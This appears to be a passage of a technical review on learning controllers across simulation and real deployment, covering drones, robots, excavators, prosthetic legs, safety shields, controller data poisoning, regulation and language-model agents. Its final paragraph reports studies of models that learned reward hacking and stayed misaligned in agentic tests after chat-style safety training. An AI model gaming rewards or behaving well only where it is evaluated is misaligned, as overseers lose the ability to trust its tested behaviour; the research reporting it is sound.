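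Kaufmann and colleagues compared training methods only in simulation, so the races don't show how often Swift would have crashed without the 50 seconds of real data. When the simulated sensing or aerodynamics became realistic, three alternatives could not finish a lap: a policy trained in the uncorrected simulator, a policy trained with domain randomisation, and a conventional controller following a precomputed path. All three improved when given Swift's model of sensing errors, but only Swift completed the course reliably. The test drew its sensing errors from the model Swift had trained on, so Swift had an advantage it might not have in a real flight.

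Later drone projects also build real data into the simulator. *Learning on the Fly*, a 2025 paper on adapting quadrotor policies, adds a learned correction to a physics model and makes the whole simulator differentiable, so the effect of a policy change on the reward can be calculated during training. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) included real data in its model of the drone. The trained policies then flew without further adjustment, but they relied on a 42-camera tracking system for position data.

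### Predicting lap times but not crashes

In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) used real data to correct the drone's sensing but not to adjust the simulator. Their drone won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, beat three human world champions and reached 28 metres per second. They trained its control network only in simulation, varying most physical properties by 40% to 50% in the more cautious versions. The drone flew well without retraining on real data, so domain randomisation can work for a racing drone, even though it failed in Swift's simulated tests.

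The drone's camera sat on a flexible mount, and its angle changed whenever the drone crashed or was repaired. After each crash or repair, the team flew the course with one of their safer controllers. Software used the drone's estimated position to draw where the gates should appear in the camera images, and searched for the camera angles at which the drawn gates best overlapped the real ones. In one test on race data, the search started about two degrees off on each axis. It raised the average overlap from 0.64 to 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match, and the angles it found were within about a degree of those from a standard calibration.

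Bahnam and colleagues trained several controllers, some fast and some cautious. The simulator predicted their real lap times well but their crash rates poorly. In simulation, each succeeded about 90% of the time. In real flights, the most reliable one did almost as well, completing 38 of 43, but the controller that won the main time trial completed only 5 of 7.

Both of that controller's crashes had a cause that the simulator left out. In very sharp turns, thrust and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, so its readings became badly wrong and the drone lost track of its position. The fix was to ignore the accelerometer at such moments and use the acceleration predicted by a model of the drone. The controller completed two of four flights before this change and all three after it. Even if the change had made no difference, both crashes would have fallen among the first four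 of the seven flights about 29% of the time. A replay of the failed flights gives better evidence, because the corrected software tracked the drone accurately right up to the crash.

Real flights also exposed a loose camera cable that corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images on ten flights, two of which ended in a crash. The team fixed this by changing the hardware. In these cases, flying the real machine made it safer by revealing faults that engineers could remove without the policy having to learn anything new.

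### Relearning only how the ground behaves

A simulator may get a robot's surroundings wrong in ways its designers can't easily correct. The policy can then adapt on the real machine, but it has little data there, and retraining the whole network on so little can destroy what it learned in simulation. *Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called SimDist, which avoids this by retraining only one part of the controller.

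The controller plans with a world model. An encoder E compresses the robot's observation o into a short list of numbers z, and a dynamics network predicts how z will change over a given sequence of actions. Two more networks estimate the reward during that sequence and the reward after it. A planner tries hundreds of action sequences in this model and favours those with the highest predicted reward. The robot carries out the first action, and the planner then plans again. On a four-legged robot, it does this 50 times a second and plans half a second ahead.

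All the parts train in simulation first. On the real robot, Levy and colleagues freeze everything except the dynamics network, which they train to minimise

Σᵢ ‖ẑₜ₊ᵢ − E(oₜ₊ᵢ)‖²

Here ẑ is the predicted description of the robot's situation, and E(o) is the description computed from the sensor readings that followed. As with Fugu's predictor, the training data comes from ordinary operation, so the robot needs neither an expert nor a measure of reward. A slippery floor changes what happens when the robot pushes off but not which outcomes are good, so the frozen parts can stay as they are.

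Levy and colleagues tested this on a Unitree Go2, a dog-sized robot. One course had two sloping panels coated with Teflon, and the robot wore slippery plastic on its feet. The other was made of memory foam, which the simulator did not model. The table shows the number of successful crossings out of 15, after about 36 minutes of real data on the slope and 32 on the foam.

| Controller | Slippery slope | Foam |
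|---|---|---|
| SimDist, trained in simulation only | 0 | 5 |
| SimDist, after real data | 14 | 15 |
| Cloned policy, trained in simulation only | 3 | 4 |
| Cloned policy, then reinforcement learning with IQL | 0 | 6 |
| Cloned policy, then reinforcement learning with RLPD | 0 | Not tested |

IQL and RLPD, two existing methods that retrain the policy directly, used the same amount of real data and the same learned reward as SimDist, but they left the robot's performance on the slope unchanged or made it worse. On the foam, RLPD made the robot so unstable during training that Levy and colleagues could not evaluate the method there. Training on real data can therefore make a controller worse, depending on the training method.

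The improvement from 0 to 14 crossings is one of the clearest gains from real data, because the robot, course and planner stayed the same. Before the update, the model predicted that a front foot would grip where it slipped. Afterwards, it predicted the slip, and the planner chose steps that allowed for it. A crossing can also fail without a fall. At the lowest speed on the foam, the controller trained only in simulation failed two of five attempts but covered an average of 2.98 of the 3 metres.

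The method also depends on simulated mistakes. The training data came partly from weaker policies and included bursts of random error in the actions, so it contained many stumbles and recoveries. When Levy and colleagues trained the model only on an expert's runs, its success rate at putting a peg into a hole fell from 90% to 10% in simulation. A planner considers many poor actions, so the model must be able to predict their outcomes. The half hour of real data was enough only because the model had already been trained on such mistakes in simulation.

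SimDist also improved at two robot-arm tasks, inserting a peg and screwing a leg into a table, with 15 to 30 minutes of real data. It completed 1.5 to 2 times as many tasks per minute as before. Zhu and colleagues' robot arms also improved after little real practice. Failure in such tasks usually means something like a dropped peg, so the gains are weak evidence about dangerous behaviour.

### An excavator that learns from scratch

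Hydraulic machines are hard to simulate because oil pressure builds up with a delay and moving one joint affects the others. In *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control via Online Learning*, Nan, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a controller directly on a 12.5-tonne excavator at ETH Zürich. The task was to move the end of the arm along a smooth path on a fixed schedule. Both the controller and its model of the machine started as networks with random weights.

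Each training episode consists of ten five-second movements. After an episode, the model trains on all the data collected so far to predict how fast the arm will be moving one step later, given its current state and the command. The algorithm then uses the model to work out how a small change to the policy would have altered the errors in the run just completed, and adjusts the policy slightly to reduce them.

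The states come from the real machine, so the model only has to predict the effect of small changes, not simulate a whole run. In the one-dimensional example plant, suppose the controller applies u = −0.7x at x = 0.4 and the next measurement is 0.2. Raising the gain to 0.8 would have lowered u by 0.04. An exact model of the plant predicts that x would then have been 0.16, and a model that underestimates the effect of u by 10% predicts 0.164. Both predict that a higher gain would have reduced the error, so learning can make progress while the model is still inaccurate.

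This reduces the experience the method needs enough to make it practical on a real machine. In a simulator of the same arm, it reached an average error of 2.5 centimetres after 2.8 hours of experience. A standard reinforcement learning method had used 1.67 hours of simulated experience in each of 8,000 rounds, or about a year and a half in total.

Training on the real excavator took 180 episodes, or 2.5 hours of movement. Nan and colleagues compared the resulting controller with two earlier controllers for the same machine.

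| Training | Real data | Average speed | Average error | Largest error | Largest error divided by top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a simulator learned from the machine's recordings | 100 minutes | 20 cm/s | 2.8 cm | 6.7 cm | 0.13 s |
| In a randomised simulator, then adapted during use | 10 minutes | 37.5 cm/s | 8.6 cm | 16.2 cm | 0.27 s |
| On the machine from scratch | 150 minutes | 52.3 cm/s | 4.5 cm | 12.4 cm | 0.10 s |

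The controller trained on the machine reached the highest speed and had the smallest error relative to speed. The controller trained in the learned simulator had the smallest errors in centimetres, but ran at less than half the speed. If the arm had been working 10 centimetres from a wall in these tests, the slower controller would have avoided the wall, but the faster one might have hit it. Training on the machine therefore improved performance, but whether it also improved safety depends on how fast the operator runs the machine.

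Learning on the machine can also compensate for changes that occur after training begins. When the excavator's load changed from a small rock to a large one, the tracking error immediately doubled. It returned to near its earlier level after five more episodes, about four minutes of movement, although the controller was given no information about the new load.

A newer method needs much less data. In *Precision at Speed* (2026), Canales, Nan and colleagues also started from scratch, on a similar 11.5-tonne excavator. Their controller uses the learned model directly to plan 25 times a second, with no separate policy to train. The model takes the last 0.6 seconds of measurements and commands as input to allow for the hydraulic delay. With 20 minutes of movement data, the largest error divided by top speed was 0.12 seconds, within the range of the earlier controllers. With 40 minutes, the arm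 stayed within a centimetre of its path on average. The machines differ slightly, and Canales and colleagues ran each version of their training only once.

Canales and colleagues restricted the excavator while it learned. Commands started at half strength and rose by a tenth of full strength per episode, and software blocked any command that would push a joint past its limit. The arm moved only through open air, and they leave explicit safety constraints and collision avoidance to future work. Both excavator studies measure accuracy and speed, but neither compares how often differently trained controllers hit something or reach a joint limit.

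### When a larger error is still safe

A controller can lose accuracy on real hardware without becoming unsafe. In *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection*, Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2024) trained a policy in simulated wind to help an eight-rotor drone stay on course. The policy could change a conventional controller's speed command by at most one metre per second in each horizontal direction. They then flew the drone five times and repeated each flight in simulation with an estimate of that day's wind.

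The real drone strayed about twice as far from its path as the simulated one. Coursey and colleagues still consider the flights acceptable if the drone has a clear corridor reaching more than 2 metres to each side. They judge safety by the average deviation, the largest deviation and the time spent outside the corridor.

They also found that the drone's orientation differed greatly between simulated and real flights. The real autopilot turned the drone to face each waypoint, while the simulated drone always faced the same way. This was a setting in the surrounding software that the developers could have matched in the simulator without collecting training data on the real drone.

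### A prosthetic leg with a learned controller

A powered prosthetic leg has motors at the knee and ankle. Its controller usually identifies what the user is doing, such as walking on level ground or climbing stairs, and then applies settings that a specialist has tuned by hand. The tuning can take up to five hours per user. A person with a lower-limb amputation takes 3,000 to 4,000 steps a day, so a controller that identifies the activity correctly on 99% of steps still makes 30 to 40 mistakes, and each one could throw the user off balance.

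*End-to-End Control of a Powered Knee-Ankle Prosthesis Towards Unified, Tuning-Free Assistance* (Shim, Nuesslein and colleagues, 2026) replaced both steps with neural networks that turn sensor readings directly into motor commands. The networks were trained open-loop on recordings of 18 people with above-knee amputations who had walked with conventional controllers on level ground, ramps and stairs. One person with an amputation and three able-bodied people, who wore the leg on an adapter, then walked with the learned controller.

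The same participants also walked with a conventional controller at the same speed. Shim and colleagues fed the sensor readings from that walk into the networks and compared the networks' outputs with the conventional controller's. They then repeated the comparison while the networks controlled the leg. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when the output matches no better than a constant average would.

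| Quantity | R² on recorded readings | R² in control of the leg | Typical error on recordings | Typical error in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle angle | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.97° | 3.14° |
| Ankle torque | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.047 Nm/kg | 0.112 Nm/kg |
| Knee angle | 0.99 | 0.98 | 3.06° | 3.14° |
| Knee torque | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.049 Nm/kg | 0.074 Nm/kg |

The ankle's learned controller agreed closely with the conventional controller on recordings, but its angle error more than tripled once its outputs affected its next inputs, a problem that cloned driving policies also have. Shim and colleagues attribute the increase to small deviations that build up. Some of it may instead come from normal variation between walks, because the same person never walks exactly the same way twice, even with the same controller.

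The network's knee torque was wrong in both tests, so feedback cannot be the main reason for the error. Near the end of each step, the network bent the knee with a torque that the conventional controller did not apply. Specialists had tuned that torque separately for each person in the training data, and the network probably learned an average of their settings. The knee angle was about three degrees off in both tests, so feedback made little difference to the angle.

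Shim and colleagues propose DAgger or a similar method to correct the ankle, but they have not tested it. Such a method would probably not correct the knee, because a network trained on more states with contradictory labels would still learn an average. For the knee, they recommend more consistent demonstrations.

None of these numbers measures falls. A leg can behave differently than it would under the conventional controller and still support its user, and the conventional controller is not necessarily the best one for that person. Shim and colleagues also added damping to keep the knee from buckling, and adjusted the damping to each participant's comfort. The study had only four participants, too few to measure a difference in the rate of falls.

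The user is also part of the control loop, because the way they move affects the sensor readings. In the training data, the ankle pushed harder as people walked faster, and the learned controller reproduced this for three of the four participants. For the fourth, who had never used the leg, the ankle pushed less at higher speeds. The network relied mainly on a sensor that measures how the user loads the leg, and this person loaded it unusually. Training on the leg's own behaviour with experienced users might not have prevented this, since a beginner would still have produced unfamiliar readings.

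Brain-computer interfaces have the same difficulty. A decoder turns recorded brain activity into cursor movements, and the user sees the cursor's errors and tries to correct them. Recordings made before the decoder takes control contain none of these corrections, so developers have long refitted decoders on data recorded while the user controls the cursor. ReFIT, a method of this kind from 2012, assumes that the user always meant to move straight towards the target, even when the cursor went elsewhere, and uses that direction as the label. As in DAgger, the decoder learns the right action for situations its own errors helped to create.

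## What can go wrong when a controller learns inside a running system?

Canales and colleagues' excavator learned in open air, but a machine in service has to learn among people and obstacles, usually while an existing controller keeps it working. The existing controller makes learning safer but also distorts the data the new controller learns from.

### Why logs can hide the effect of steering

Suppose an engineer wants to estimate b, the effect of the control action on the one-dimensional example plant, from operating logs:

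x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + b u(k) + w(k)

The true b is 1. The existing controller applies u = −1.2x, and w is the slowly changing wind from before, in which each push is 0.9 times the previous one plus a small new random part. Nobody measures the wind. The engineer knows the factor 1.2, so subtracting 1.2x(k) from x(k+1) leaves y(k) = b u(k) + w(k). Fitting a straight line to the recorded values of u and y gives, with plenty of data,

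b̂ = cov(y, u)/var(u) = b + cov(w, u)/var(u)

Under this controller, x(k) equals the previous push, so u(k) = −1.2w(k−1). If the pushes have variance σ², the covariance of w(k) and u(k) is −1.2 × 0.9σ² = −1.08σ², and the variance of u is 1.44σ². The estimate is therefore 1 − 1.08/1.44 = 0.25.

Steering looks only a quarter as effective as it is, because the controller tends to steer left when the wind is pushing right. An engineer who trusted this estimate would choose a gain of 1.2/0.25 = 4.8 to bring x to zero in one step. In practice, each step would multiply x by 1.2 − 4.8 = −3.6, so the vehicle would swing from side to side, further each time, until it crashed. Longer logs would give the same wrong estimate.

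Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, calls this the closed-loop identification error and describes it as a general result of recording data under feedback. In the example, however, independent pushes would cause no bias, because the current push would be unrelated to the current action. The bias appears when the disturbance persists, or when the controller can sense a disturbance that isn't recorded in the log.

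One remedy is to add a small random signal e to the controller's actions and record it. The signal is independent of the wind, so cov(y, e)/cov(u, e) gives the correct value of 1. CausalSim relied on randomly assigned controllers for much the same reason. But the signal also disturbs the system. In the example, a signal with the same variance as the wind doubles the variance of x. A weaker signal disturbs the system less but requires more data.

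### Too little movement to learn from

The problem gets worse if the engineer doesn't know the plant's growth factor either. A plant that multiplies x by 3 and responds 2.5 times as strongly to steering as the real plant would produce the same values of x and u under u = −1.2x, because 3 − 1.2 × 2.5 and 1.2 − 1.2 × 1 are both zero. The two plants behave differently only when the controller changes. With a gain of 0.7, x halves at each step on the real plant but grows by 25% on the other.

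As a controller gets better at holding a system steady, its data contain less information about how the system would respond to anything else. Lippi calls this the identifiability trap.

Lippi's simulations show what can happen when a network learns from such data. They use a single joint, loosely modelled on an exoskeleton:

x(k+1) = 1.05x(k) + 0.15x(k)³ + u(k) + w(k)

A conventional controller first made the joint follow a small wave, between −0.3 and 0.3 radians, for 150 steps. The cubic term would add 1.2 at 2 radians, but at 0.3 radians it adds only 0.004, much less than a typical random push of 0.025, so the recordings contained almost no trace of it. Lippi trained a small network on these recordings and then ran it alongside the conventional controller while the joint followed a much larger wave.

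With the network's weights frozen, the joint went out of control in 64 of 100 runs. Lippi calls the performance lost by deploying a frozen network the action error, because the network's actions move the system away from the states it was trained on. The larger wave would have moved the joint away from those states anyway, so this test can't separate the effect of the wave from that of the network's actions. It does show that removing the identification error is not enough, because the frozen model still distorted the size of the movement by 48% when Lippi used a method designed to eliminate that error.

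Lippi then let the network keep learning, with one small update per time step. The best weights now change with the situation, and Lippi calls the gap between them and the current weights the tracking error. In the simulations, Lippi measured it by the joint's mean squared distance from the wave.

| Controller | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.2037 |
| With a frozen network | 0.1218 |
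| With a network that keeps learning | 0.0044 |
| With a network that learns too slowly | 0.7096 |
| With a network that learns too fast | 19.3110 |

These averages cover only the 36 stable runs, so they don't show how often the learning network would have lost control in the other 64. A classical adaptive controller, which adjusts the parameters of a fixed formula, had an error of 0.0062, close to the learning network's. On this task, most of the benefit came from adapting during operation, and using a neural network to do it added little.

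### Learning faster than the plant settles

The network that learned too fast left the joint more than 4 radians from its target on average, in a simulation that stops the joint at 5 radians. The example plant shows how rapid learning can destabilise a previously stable system.

Suppose the controller uses the expert's rule, u = −0.7x, and also subtracts a learned correction c for a steady wind w. After each step, it adjusts c in proportion to x, with learning rate η:

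x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w − c(k)
c(k+1) = c(k) + ηx(k)

If x settled completely before every update, it would reach 2(w − c), and each update would multiply the remaining error, w − c, by 1 − 2η. Any positive η below 1 would shrink the error, and η = 0.6 would remove 80% of it in a single update. But x is still moving when the next update comes, so c responds to wind effects that earlier updates have already begun to correct. Together, the two equations are stable only for η below 0.5. At η = 0.6, x and c oscillate, with swings that grow by about 5% per step.

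Lippi's remedy is to have the network learn slowly on top of a fast conventional controller, which keeps the system stable whatever the network's weights. Lippi proves that learning then converges if the learning rate stays below 2/L, where L is the maximum curvature of the loss (how quickly its slope can change as the weights change). The proof assumes that the plant has already settled. In the example, that assumption would give a limit of 1 instead of 0.5, so designers need a margin below 2/L.

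Lippi's analysis also holds only near an operating point, and it assumes that the conventional controller stabilises the system there. The simulated joint had such a controller throughout, yet most runs with the frozen network failed, because the cubic term grows quickly as the joint moves further out. Keeping a conventional controller as a baseline therefore protects the system only within the range where that controller can stabilise it. Lippi also notes that calculating L while a network is running is impractical, and instead limited the size of each update in the simulations.

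### Forgetting what rarely happens

A network that updates after every measurement fits the current operating conditions and can lose accuracy in others. Lippi considers this harmless for a simple repeating movement but not for a machine that switches abruptly between modes, such as some exoskeletons.

If a car's controller trained only on the last 30 days of driving, its data would contain no snow by July. Its steering on snow could get worse with each update, and driving in July would not reveal the problem. Average performance might even improve, because the controller could use all its capacity for dry roads.

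Designers can reduce forgetting by mixing stored examples with new ones. Pomerleau did this on a small scale with a store of 200 varied scenes, and DAgger keeps all its earlier data. Lippi suggested a store of past experience for machines with abrupt switches but did not test one. If the store is limited in size, designers also have to favour rare events, because a random selection would be mostly ordinary driving.

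Updating a controller less often gives engineers more time to check for forgetting. It may barely reduce performance where conditions are stable, since daily retraining did not measurably improve Fugu.

### Exploration behind a shield

Reinforcement learning has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict well. On a running system, some of those actions could cause the crash that the training is supposed to prevent. Designers therefore often put a shield between the policy and the machine. The shield predicts which states each proposed action could lead to and hands control to a conventional controller if any of them is unsafe.

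The shield blocks more actions when it guards against larger disturbances. Suppose the example vehicle is at x = 0.2, there is a wall at 0.35, and the policy proposes u = 0. The next position will be 0.24 + w. If the shield guards against pushes of up to 0.15, it blocks the action because the vehicle could reach 0.39, past the wall. If recent data suggest that pushes stay below 0.05, the vehicle can reach at most 0.29, and the shield can allow the action, provided the vehicle could still recover from there.

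In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) learned such bounds during flight. Their small drone flew through a narrowing artificial canyon, so the air from its own rotors disturbed it more and more. At each step, software compared the drone's movement with a simple model's prediction and treated the difference as the disturbance. A regression then predicted the mean and standard deviation of the disturbance over the next few steps. The shield allowed for disturbances within three standard deviations of the mean and checked that the drone could return to its current state.

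Hadjiloizou and colleagues flew five times in the canyon with each version of the shield. With learned bounds, 63.1% of the policy's actions passed the shield's safety check, compared with 25.0% with fixed worst-case bounds. The policy did not train when the conventional controller took over, so the learned bounds gave it far more experience to learn from.

The percentages don't measure crashes, and each version of the shield used its own bounds to define safety. The policy was also trained to match the conventional controller's actions, so the flights did not test whether a shield would let it safely learn to do better than that controller. Hadjiloizou and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover sudden disturbances, such as a person pushing the drone mid-flight. Recent data from calm conditions can't predict such a push, and narrower bounds leave less margin for one.

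### A learned barrier in the wind

A control barrier function can limit a policy's actions more gradually than a shield that simply accepts or rejects them. If d is the drone's distance from an obstacle's centre, in metres, and it must stay at least 1 metre away, the function can be h = d² − 1, which is negative when the drone is too close. In its simplest form, the safety condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

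with α a positive constant. The drone may approach quickly while h is large, but it must slow down as h shrinks, and h must not fall any further once it reaches zero. A drone's commands change its acceleration rather than its speed, so the working version applies the same idea twice. Software then chooses the permitted action closest to the one the drone's main controller wanted.

Wind can break this guarantee because the condition depends on predicting how the drone will move. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, trained a network in flight to predict the effect of the wind. They used conformal prediction, a statistical method, to base a safety margin on roughly the 90th percentile of recent prediction errors. Like Lippi, they kept learning separate from fast control. The barrier corrected the drone's commands 100 times a second and updated its margin 10 times a second,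 while the network produced a new model about twice a second.

A 38-gram drone flew figures of eight around two obstacles while three large fans blew wind at 7.6 metres per second. The table shows averages over five trials.

| Barrier | Time too close | Average distance outside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound, no learned model | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Two earlier adaptive barriers | about 53% | 0.06 m |
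| Network trained in flight, from 500 samples | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Network trained in flight, from 2,400 samples | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Network trained beforehand | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
| The same, after a second round of training | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

The barrier without a learned model was the safest. Learning let the drone fly closer to the obstacles, which may matter in a narrow space, but it did not lead to fewer violations than this cautious method. The earlier adaptive barriers did much worse because they relied on a formula for the disturbance that did not fit the wind.

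Starting to use the network too early also led to larger violations of the limit. With only 500 samples, about four seconds of flight, the drone came roughly 12 centimetres inside the limit at its closest. With 2,400 samples, about 20 seconds, it came less than a centimetre inside.

The second round of pre-training used data from flights with the learned barrier, so it matched deployment more closely than the first round, which used flights with the cautious barrier. But after the second round, the drone spent over three times as much of its time too close as it had before. Five trials are too few to show that the extra training did harm, but there was no sign that it made the drone safer.

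In the wind test, Pan and colleagues calculated the margin from a rough estimate of the disturbance. They also proved that a wider margin guarantees safety if the drone's dynamics and path are smooth enough. In a simulation with a changing disturbance, however, the wider margin removed the advantage that learning was supposed to bring, because it kept the drone an average of 2.62 metres outside the limit, compared with 1.59 metres for the barrier without a learned model.

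### Operating data from an attacker

In a data poisoning attack, someone influences a controller by tampering with the data it learns from. Suppose the engineer's logs contain 1,000 genuine records of the example plant. The actions are small, with an average u² of 0.01, so Σu² = 10. If we ignore the wind, Σuy is also 10, and the estimated effect of steering is Σuy/Σu² = 1. An attacker then adds ten false records with u = 1 and y = −1. These raise Σu² to 20 and lower Σuy to 0, so the estimate falls to zero.

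The false records make up only 1% of the data, but each has 100 times the weight of an average genuine record because least squares gives large actions more influence. A well-regulated system is especially vulnerable because its genuine records contain few large actions. Rejecting implausible records would stop this crude attack, but it might not stop a slow attack that uses plausible values.

An attacker may not need access to the software. Other drivers could repeatedly cut in front of a learning car until it became too cautious to merge. If a shield learns its bounds, an attacker could keep conditions calm until the bounds shrank, then apply a strong push. A fixed minimum for the bounds would limit the damage, but it would also block more actions. Neither drone study tested this kind of attack.

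### Testing and repairing an update before release

Most of these hazards are easier to control if the running system only collects data. Engineers can train a copy offline, test it on rare and dangerous cases, compare it with the current version, and release it only if it passes. Updates then can't interact with the plant from moment to moment, and engineers have time to look for forgotten skills or suspicious data. But feedback still biases the logs, and the new version may reach states the old one never visited.

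Ordinary tests can also miss rare failures. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a simulated car, and the controller had no failures in 1,000 test runs. By a standard statistical rule, this shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. When they tried to verify the controller mathematically, they found a possible safety violation after three steps.

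The ReachECO method works with controllers that divide the possible states into cells and use one fixed action in each. A verification program starts with a box of states, calculates another box that contains every state the system could reach next, and repeats this step by step. If a box includes an unsafe state, the program searches for a different action that avoids it. It changes only the cells that need a new action and then verifies the result.

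The search for a repair often has to go back several steps. For example, a car might be 8 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second. If it can brake at 5 metres per second squared at most, it needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to match the other car's speed. No action can now prevent the crash, so the repair must change an earlier action.

For the car that had passed 1,000 tests, the repair took 42 seconds and changed 39 cells. Some of those cells may have been safe already, because the boxes overestimate where the car can go.

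Kresse and colleagues also repaired five cruise controllers that had to avoid hitting a car ahead. All five then passed verification, which means no collision is possible at any time under the assumed dynamics and starting states. When the program had advance information about which states made a crash unavoidable, it changed 8.2% of the cells on average. Retraining the networks on the failures a verifier found also produced safe controllers, but changed about 97% of the cells. Continuing reinforcement learning without the information about unavoidable crashes never produced a controller that passed every test run.

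A local repair leaves most of the tested behaviour unchanged, which is a clear advantage over retraining. So far it works only for systems with few state variables and a known model, which rules out a controller that drives from camera images. The proof also covers only the disturbances and delays in the model, so it can miss the same problems that a simulator misses.

### What regulators require

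US medical regulators treat learning after release as a series of planned updates. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows manufacturers to include a predetermined change control plan in an application to market a device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

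The FDA's 2024 version of the guidance covers both devices that update themselves automatically and those that need a person to approve each update. Under the guidance, manufacturers should set acceptance criteria in advance and test with data not used in training, generally from several other sites. The guidance is not binding, but a 2022 law provides the legal basis for plans for such updates. Healthcare Dive reported around the time of the 2024 version that AI-based devices then on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change during use.

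Under *Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists these loops among the causes of distribution shift.

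A controller's outputs always influence its later inputs, so the practical question is which mitigation measures are good enough. Article 15 does not limit learning rates or prescribe a particular test. It lists backup and fail-safe plans, which could include keeping a conventional controller, as ways to achieve robustness. It also requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

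These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set their start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Most high-risk systems on the market by the relevant date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The same law moves machinery to separate rules. The Commission must write these rules to reflect the AI Act's requirements, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

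## Does the same gap affect language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a controller that uses tools such as a command line, a web browser or a shop's order system. The model writes a command, reads the result and writes the next command. By contrast, a chatbot that answers a single question is much like a program that labels photographs, because its answer has no effect on the next question.

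Suppose an agent has to fix a bug and edits the wrong file on its third turn. From then on, its tests run on the altered code, and some of the error messages it reads come from its own mistake. The mistake also stays in the record of the session, which the model reads before each new command. At turn t, its input is

sₜ = (x, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

where x is the task, the a's are the agent's earlier commands and the o's are their results. If a model has trained only on a stronger model's successful sessions, it has seen few records that contain mistakes like its own.

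An agent's commands consist of tokens (words or parts of words), so a command can match the teacher's exactly, whereas a car's steering angle almost never does. The T²ε bound therefore suits agents better than the results on exponential growth do. It is often too pessimistic, though, because two different commands may do the same job, and an agent can undo many mistakes, for example by restoring an earlier version of a file, although emails and payments are harder to take back.

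Developers also often judge an agent only by the end result, such as whether the finished code passes its tests. Detours and any damage the agent did on the way then don't lower its score, so a high success rate is weak evidence of safety.

### Sharing control with a teacher

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted DAgger to agents that repair software. The students were two small language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a coding model with 30 billion. Each task came from a real problem report for an open-source program. The agent had up to 100 turns to search the code, edit it and submit a fix. A fix counted as successful if it passed a set of tests.

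At every turn, software chose at random whether to run the student's command or the teacher's. Either way, the student trained on the teacher's command. The teacher controlled every turn in the first round of data collection, 80% of turns in the second and 60% in the last three. In another version, based on the AggreVaTe algorithm, the student controlled the first part of a session, up to 40 turns, and the teacher finished it.

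Li and colleagues compared these methods with three others. Supervised training used 684 of the teacher's own sessions, all of which passed the tests. In on-policy distillation, the student worked alone and received a score for each token it wrote, based on the teacher's probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the only feedback was whether the finished code passed. The table shows the share of 466 problems solved from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark separate from the training tasks.

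| Training | 4-billion student | 8-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Teacher's sessions only | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The smaller student solved about 20 more tasks when trained with mixed turns than when trained on the teacher's sessions, and the larger student solved about 30 more. The two methods used different amounts of training data, but when Li and colleagues gave the smaller student the same number of training samples under each method, it solved 26 of 100 tasks with mixed turns and 19 with the teacher's sessions. The reinforcement learning result is less informative because that method used only 293 training tasks.

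A further measurement suggests that distribution shift is a cause. Li and colleagues let the smaller student work alone and measured how far its token probabilities diverged from the teacher's, where 0 means no difference. When the student trained on the teacher's sessions, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. When it trained on mixed turns, the divergence stayed near 0.10.

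But the best method didn't match deployment most closely. When the teacher controls 60% of turns, the chance that the student controls any given five turns in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, whereas in deployment the student controls every turn. On-policy distillation trains entirely on the student's own sessions, yet it solved fewer tasks. Li and colleagues' explanation is that a weak student working alone soon gets stuck, so the teacher's feedback goes to sessions that make no progress. The two methods also use the teacher's feedback differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the states each one trains on.

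Li and colleagues measured task success and sorted the failures by type, such as editing the wrong file. They did not measure whether the agents did any damage.

### Well behaved in chat, less so with tools

Safety studies have mostly looked at a simpler mismatch, in which developers train a model to behave well in conversations and then deploy it as an agent. The situation is unfamiliar from the first turn, before the agent has made any mistakes.

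In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described models that had learned reward hacking, or getting a high reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The models had also become misaligned more broadly, acting against their developers' intentions in other ways. The researchers then gave them ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but that in some agentic tests the models still misbehaved up to 70% as often as before.

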